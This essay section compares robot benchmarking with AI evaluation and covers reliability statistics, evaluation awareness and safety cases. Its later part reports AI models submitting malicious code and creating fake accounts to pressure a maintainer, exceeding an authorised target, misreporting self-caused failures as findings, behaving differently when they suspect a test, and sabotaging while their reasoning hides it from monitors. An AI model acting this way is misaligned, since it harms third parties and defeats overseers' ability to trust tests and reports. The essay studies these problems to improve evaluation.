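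Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in RoboChallenge. Entrants run their models on their own computers and send commands to the robot over the internet, so the organisers cannot check which model is in control. In theory, a person could be controlling the robot instead. The organisers rely on entrants' honesty and encourage them to release their code.

### Rankings from many places

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting outside evaluators choose the tasks. Evaluators at seven universities used the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server assigned an evaluator two unnamed models. The evaluator set up any scene, chose any instruction and ran the models one after the other, then scored each model's progress from 0 to 100 and said which they preferred. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons of seven models.

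A standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking is to give each model an ability score, *θ*, and assume that model A beats model B with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). A model with a one-point lead then wins about 73% of the time. RoboArena added terms for task difficulty, because a task that neither model can do doesn't show which is better.

To check the rankings, the evaluators also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from this exhaustive test better than a conventional test did, even though the conventional test had 44 runs per model on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the exhaustive ranking came from the same tasks and scenes as its comparisons. Still, for people who want to use a general-purpose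 robot in many places, a ranking from many places is probably more trustworthy than one from a single laboratory.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, shows how far rankings can shift. Its full-time operators tested five robot models and three general AI agents in offices, homes, food courts, factories and other real places. In the first part, the operators made 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, and no system received extra training for the task. In the second part, the researchers gave each robot model the same 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and tested it again.

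The first ranking poorly predicted the second, and models changed places substantially on all three types of robot that appeared in both parts. Rankings also differed between robots. Agreement across the robots and their tasks was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. One model led on a cheap single arm, while another led on a research arm and a two-armed robot. Anyone who chose a model from one leaderboard could easily have picked the wrong one for a different robot.

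A ranking can also be stable when every system is unreliable. On Unitree's G1 humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks, but the models averaged between 13% and 23% progress. Scoring partial progress gives more information per run, which helps researchers decide what to improve. It is less useful to a buyer, who needs the task finished.

The 2026 AgiBot World Challenge began with automated online tests in simulation and ended with a final on real robots in Vienna. According to The Robot Report, 526 teams from 27 countries entered its two tracks. A team from the phone maker vivo won the track on turning an understanding of a task into action, according to AAP's *vivo Robotics Team Wins ICRA 2026 AGIBOT World Challenge*. The organiser, the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, supplied the training data, the simulator and the robot. AGIBOT described the contest as an advance on judging by simulation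 scores alone because it focused on stability on a real robot. That is fair, and the entrants did face a test they didn't control, but the contest was not an independent test of AGIBOT's own robot or simulator.

### Ten clean repetitions for a response robot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked out a stricter approach years earlier for robots that help bomb squads and rescue teams. It develops standard tests with ASTM International, a standards body. Each test isolates one ability, such as climbing stairs, crossing rough ground or searching a maze, on apparatus that any laboratory can build. NIST says this makes results from different places and dates directly comparable.

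In one driving test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), an operator steers the robot along a line, keeping the line between its wheels or tracks, goes around an obstacle at each end, and repeats the lap until time runs out. The score sheet counts a lap as a fault if anyone touches the robot, gives the operator visual or spoken help, or has to repair the apparatus. It also gives the number of laps needed to claim 80% reliability with 80% confidence. The last column below shows how strict each requirement is.

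| Repetitions | Faults allowed | Chance that a robot with exactly 80% reliability passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 11% |
| 20 | 1 | 7% |
| 30 | 3 | 12% |

Each requirement alone is stricter than necessary, since 80% confidence would allow a robot with exactly 80% reliability a 20% chance of passing. The extra margin is useful if a tester continues after a fault. If that robot could go on from 10 to 20 to 30 repetitions and stop as soon as it qualified, it would pass about 19.5% of the time, so the claim of 80% confidence would still hold.

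NIST's instructions also address several weaknesses of contests. A team must keep the same robot configuration for the whole series of tests, so it cannot fit one arm for lifting and a lighter one for speed. Operators work where they cannot see or hear the robot, and they should be experts so that the results reflect the best the robot can do. Using experts makes robots easier to compare, but a fire crew with less practice should expect worse results.

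The standard is still modest, since a robot that just meets it fails one time in five. But buyers know exactly what meeting it means. According to NIST, military and civilian organisations have used the ground-robot tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots for dealing with improvised bombs.

NIST originally designed one of its test terrains, made of stacked crates, for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but the robots were too big and heavy for it, so the organisers used cinder blocks. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025), presented at a workshop on humanoid standards, lists the response-robot tests among the methods that could apply to humanoids.

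### Can simulation replace real runs?

Real runs take a lot of work because someone has to reset the scene and repair the robot. Simulated runs need little more than computer time, and some evidence suggests that they rank models correctly. NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-world scores. NVIDIA has an interest in promoting simulation, but other people produced the RoboArena scores, which makes the comparison more credible.

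Ranking models correctly is easier than predicting how often they will fail. A simulator could overstate every model's success rate by 20 percentage points and still rank them correctly. Toyota's researchers expected their robots to do better in simulation, where there is less uncertainty, but the real robots did better on two of the three tasks tested both ways. On one, turning a mug upright, the difference was probably due to a time limit that stopped simulated runs just before the robot finished. The team could not explain the difference on the other, placing a kiwi fruit in the centre of a table.

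The *RoboDojo* benchmark (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated tasks for quick feedback and 18 real-world tasks, because simulators do not fully capture contact between objects, movement errors or sensor noise.

Simulation can also reduce the number of real runs needed. Testers can start real and simulated runs from the same positions, measure how closely the outcomes match, and use a large number of simulated runs to correct the real average. If the correlation between real and simulated outcomes is *r*, this multiplies the number of real runs needed by 1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the number, but 0.3 would save only 9%. Testers still need real runs to measure the correlation, and it may be lowest for the rare failures that matter most. A simulator that doesn't model worn joints or hot motors can't reproduce the failures they cause.

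Choosing which real runs to do, and when to stop, can also reduce the number needed. Nguyen and colleagues found that pairing models whose order was still uncertain gave about 90% agreement with their final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random pairing took roughly 1,000. Toyota's team used a statistical test that allows testing to stop as soon as the difference between two models is clear. Both methods save the most runs when the models differ greatly, and neither helps much to show that a single robot almost never fails.

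### Testing until something breaks

Another option is to keep a robot running until it fails, then repair it and continue. This suits machines that work continuously, and a long test can reveal wear and overheating that short runs miss. ASTM (2023) has a standard method of this kind for measuring the endurance and reliability of response robots as they run continuously over repeatable rough terrain.

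A single failure gives only a rough estimate of a robot's reliability. Suppose a robot runs for 100 hours and then breaks down. If its failure rate is constant, the 95% interval for its mean time between failures runs from about 27 hours to almost 4,000. After ten failures, the true failure rate probably lies between about half and 1.7 times the estimate. The precision depends on the number of failures, so a more reliable robot takes longer to measure. Collecting ten failures takes about 50 runs if the robot fails once in five runs, and about 10,000 if it fails once in a thousand.

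The picking robot Cartman needed 11 interventions in 7.2 hours on a single day. This gives a 95% interval of about 22 to 79 minutes for the average time between interventions, which is precise enough to plan staffing. The winning run in Amazon's contest lasted less than half an hour, too short to give such an estimate.

Testing until failure works for Cartman because a failed grasp has almost no consequences. It is much less attractive for a humanoid that may destroy an arm when it falls, and no one could responsibly use it to measure how often a car kills people. For severe harms, testers have to count milder, more frequent events, as Bishop proposed, and find separate evidence of how often those events become serious.

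## What follows for claims about AI capability and safety

A safety claim needs more runs to support it than a capability claim does. A capability claim is that a system can do something, and one genuine success can establish it, as with Physical Intelligence's robot and its key. A safety claim is that harmful failures are rare in every condition the system will meet, including conditions nobody has listed. A showcase without failures is only weak evidence for that, because the rule of three limits what any failure-free record can show and because somebody chose the conditions for every run.

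People make both kinds of claim about AI models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers usually measure these models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Benchmarks have many of the same weaknesses as robot contests, though testers can repeat them far more often. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is a harder problem and one that robots do not have.

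### Failing a test and lacking an ability

Some arguments for safety rest on a model's inability to do something harmful. For example, if a model cannot write working attack code, nobody has to worry about it attacking anything. A single success refutes a claim of inability, and a failure in testing supports the claim only if the testers gave the model every reasonable chance to succeed.

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored very badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that improved its scores. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations so that it could keep using its previous work. With both settings, GPT-5.6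 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official set-up.

If that game had tested a dangerous skill, a tester using the official set-up would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked it. A configuration mistake similarly lowered Team ViGIR's score at Pomona. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks a skill. This is reassuring for a developer whose system scored poorly, but worrying for anyone who treats low scores as proof of safety.

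AI models also face people who deliberately try to make them fail, which the robots at Pomona did not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looks for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The time its experts needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

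A low failure rate on ordinary requests offers little reassurance against an attacker, who can keep trying. If one request in 10,000 got through and an attacker automatically sent 10,000 independent requests, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Making an attack take hours longer is useful because it will deter many attackers, but it does not support a claim that the safeguards will withstand a persistent one.

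### One model with two scores

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, now reports results for two set-ups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. The model's successor shows a similar gap.

| Set-up | What the model keeps as it plays | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | 70.3% |
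| Provider Adapter | Its reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the lower one. No person helps during the game in either set-up, so the 99.9% reflects real capability, unlike the performance of a robot with a hidden operator. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

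The human results do not separate the best case from the typical case. According to *VISTA* (2026), the organisers tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game for up to 30 minutes without instructions. They kept a game if at least two people finished it. People can therefore solve every game they kept, but any one person might fail at many of them. If only two of ten people finish a game, the success rate is 20%, which would look poor for a robot. The human baseline for the number of actions also excludes everyone who did not complete the level.

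The two scores differ by 37 points, a gap large enough to belong in the headline. The score most relevant to a customer is the one from the set-up closest to their own. Customers can copy a software setting much more easily than Amazon could have copied the open boxes used by the winner of its last picking contest, but a company whose software keeps only short notes between steps may get results closer to the lower score.

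Benchmarks can also mislead if developers tune a model to the questions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize limits this by reporting top scores only on tasks it has not made public. Amazon withheld some of the products used in its contest for the same reason.

### How quickly failures disappear

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows what happened next.

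| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The claim that the July score proved AI models could not cope with unfamiliar games was out of date in eight weeks. Robot cars, by contrast, took almost 13 years to go from the Urban Challenge to a public driverless service.

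Part of the jump from 7.78% to 99.95% came from the change of set-up. The 7.78% was probably measured on the official set-up, since that was the one OpenAI complained about in July, while the 99.95% matches the score with the adapter. GPT-6 Astra still scored 62.7% on the official set-up, about eight times its predecessor's score, so most of the improvement probably came from the model. The improvement was far from universal, as Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, scored 2.82%.

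Developers can fix safety failures quickly too. In a test OpenAI reported when it launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Even ten clean runs would be convincing evidence of an improvement, because a model that still failed 48% of the time would have only about a one in 700 chance of producing them. But a model that failed 26% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance, so ten clean runs would not rule out a failure rate that high. Fixing a known failure also does not show how many unknown ones remain.

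### Work that an employer or client would accept

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to staff. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with work that satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading checklist (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for changes.

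A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the labour, because the remaining items may be the hard ones and somebody has to find the mistakes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on Hong's real-work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. An employer choosing between them by the index would have missed this large difference. The ranking of RoboColosseum's robot models shifted similarly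 when the robot or the training changed.

However, Epoch AI's test can make progress look slower than it is. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and they now partly automate that work. If they keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average could stay at 65% while AI does more of the job.

The Remote Labor Index uses a more direct measure. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's work on the same projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The highest success rate on the 240 projects rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

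Claude Fable 5, which reached 16.1% on the freelance projects, also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in ARC Prize's series. The freelance projects include architecture, animation and 3D design, and clients want a finished product, so one serious flaw can make a project fail even if the model did most of it well. With about 39 successes in 240 projects, the 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 22%, which is narrow enough to show that the agents improved and that they still failed on most projects.

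### Thousands of runs at low cost

Testing software is much easier than testing robots, because testers can start every run from exactly the same state and have nothing to tidy or repair. A software tester could run a short task as many times in a day as Toyota's researchers ran tasks on real robots in their whole study. This largely solves the problem of small samples for failures that happen fairly often.

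But more runs of the same scenarios do not test a model in new ones. An average failure rate of 1% over 20 scenarios could mean that the model rarely fails in any of them, or that it fails in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 19. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more failures than the average suggests. A million runs would make the 1% very precise without showing how the model would do in a 21st scenario, which is the same problem robots had when they left their practice courses.

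Wide use also raises the standard a model must meet. A popular model may perform millions of tasks a day, and all its copies may share a weakness because they run the same software.

Frequent updates can also make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026. Earlier results remain relevant if the new model behaves like the old one, but developers need to check this because updates are meant to change what the model does. They can easily rerun all the old tests, but they can't quickly recreate months of experience with real users.

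### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a robot arm in a competition, an AI model can pick up clues that it is being tested, and this may change what it does. Researchers call recognizing a test evaluation awareness. The clues might include an unusually convenient temptation or a company whose files look invented.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. In an earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked to, though this does not prove that they did so unprompted.

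Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour in deployment if a model can suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of test runs. It will then misbehave in only 0.2% of test runs. A tester who does 300 runs has a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour and, if so, would conclude by the rule of three that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

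Only about 12 of those 300 runs are evidence of how the model acts when it does not suspect a test, and 12 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Ten times as many runs would help. But if the model recognised every test, no number of runs could distinguish a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one, because both would pass.

This is the worst case, because a model that mentions a possible test may still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to find out how often recognizing a test affects what a model does. An investigator reviewed transcripts of automated tests using tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

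In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that this leaves out the most important information, which is whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and by how much. The objection is fair, because a share of 43% is consistent with a large difference between tests and real use, or with many small choices that don't affect safety. Testers could learn more by changing only the clues that reveal a test and comparing the model's behaviour, much as Bonn's team changed only its robot's head movement.

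### Bad behaviour that a model treats as pretend

Bad results can also be harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the task, though nobody was harmed. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

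*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, which makes the attack harder to excuse as an honest mistake. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

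They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones during a test could make the same mistake in ordinary use. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion than bad behaviour, since a badly behaved model that recognises a test has a reason to act well.

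According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of tests. The test results fit both explanations, but better training would make the models safer in real use, while greater awareness of tests might not.

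### Evidence from outside the test

Because tests have these limits, developers and governments increasingly combine them with other evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A test result can support one step, but the argument also has to include reasons to expect the result to hold outside the test.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, takes a similar approach. It describes specific ways the model could cause harm, then considers how people use it, experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets. This is better than relying on one score, because other evidence could still hold even if the model recognised tests. But Anthropic still chooses and weighs the evidence about its own product, and experience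 with earlier models helps only if the new one resembles them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends that developers release models in stages, collect live data, handle incidents and periodically renew permission to operate. It describes NIST's 2026 work on monitoring and UK AISI's work on safety cases as moving in the same direction. Waymo expanded in roughly this way, starting with safety drivers and building up a record of miles driven.

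Outside testers can reduce the developer's control over the evidence. UK AISI tests leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But an independent tester who sees only a model's answers has the same problem as the developer, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) therefore calls for testers to get more access to a model's internal workings. Apollo tests models itself and would benefit from such access, but the case for it is strong when testers can't tell from answers alone whether a model behaves well only in tests.

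UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three stages of oversight: audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigations after incidents. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

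The earlier sabotage study shows how a monitor could miss sabotage. When Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that had already begun, its reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two older Claude models. UK AISI used this measure to identify cases where a model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. It was unsure of the cause.

Records from real use are therefore harder to interpret for AI models than for driverless cars. A car crash usually leaves visible damage and someone to report it, while a subtle flaw that a model puts into a program may go unnoticed for months. If monitors catch only one failure in ten, the true failure rate is ten times the recorded rate, and keeping records for longer will not correct the error.
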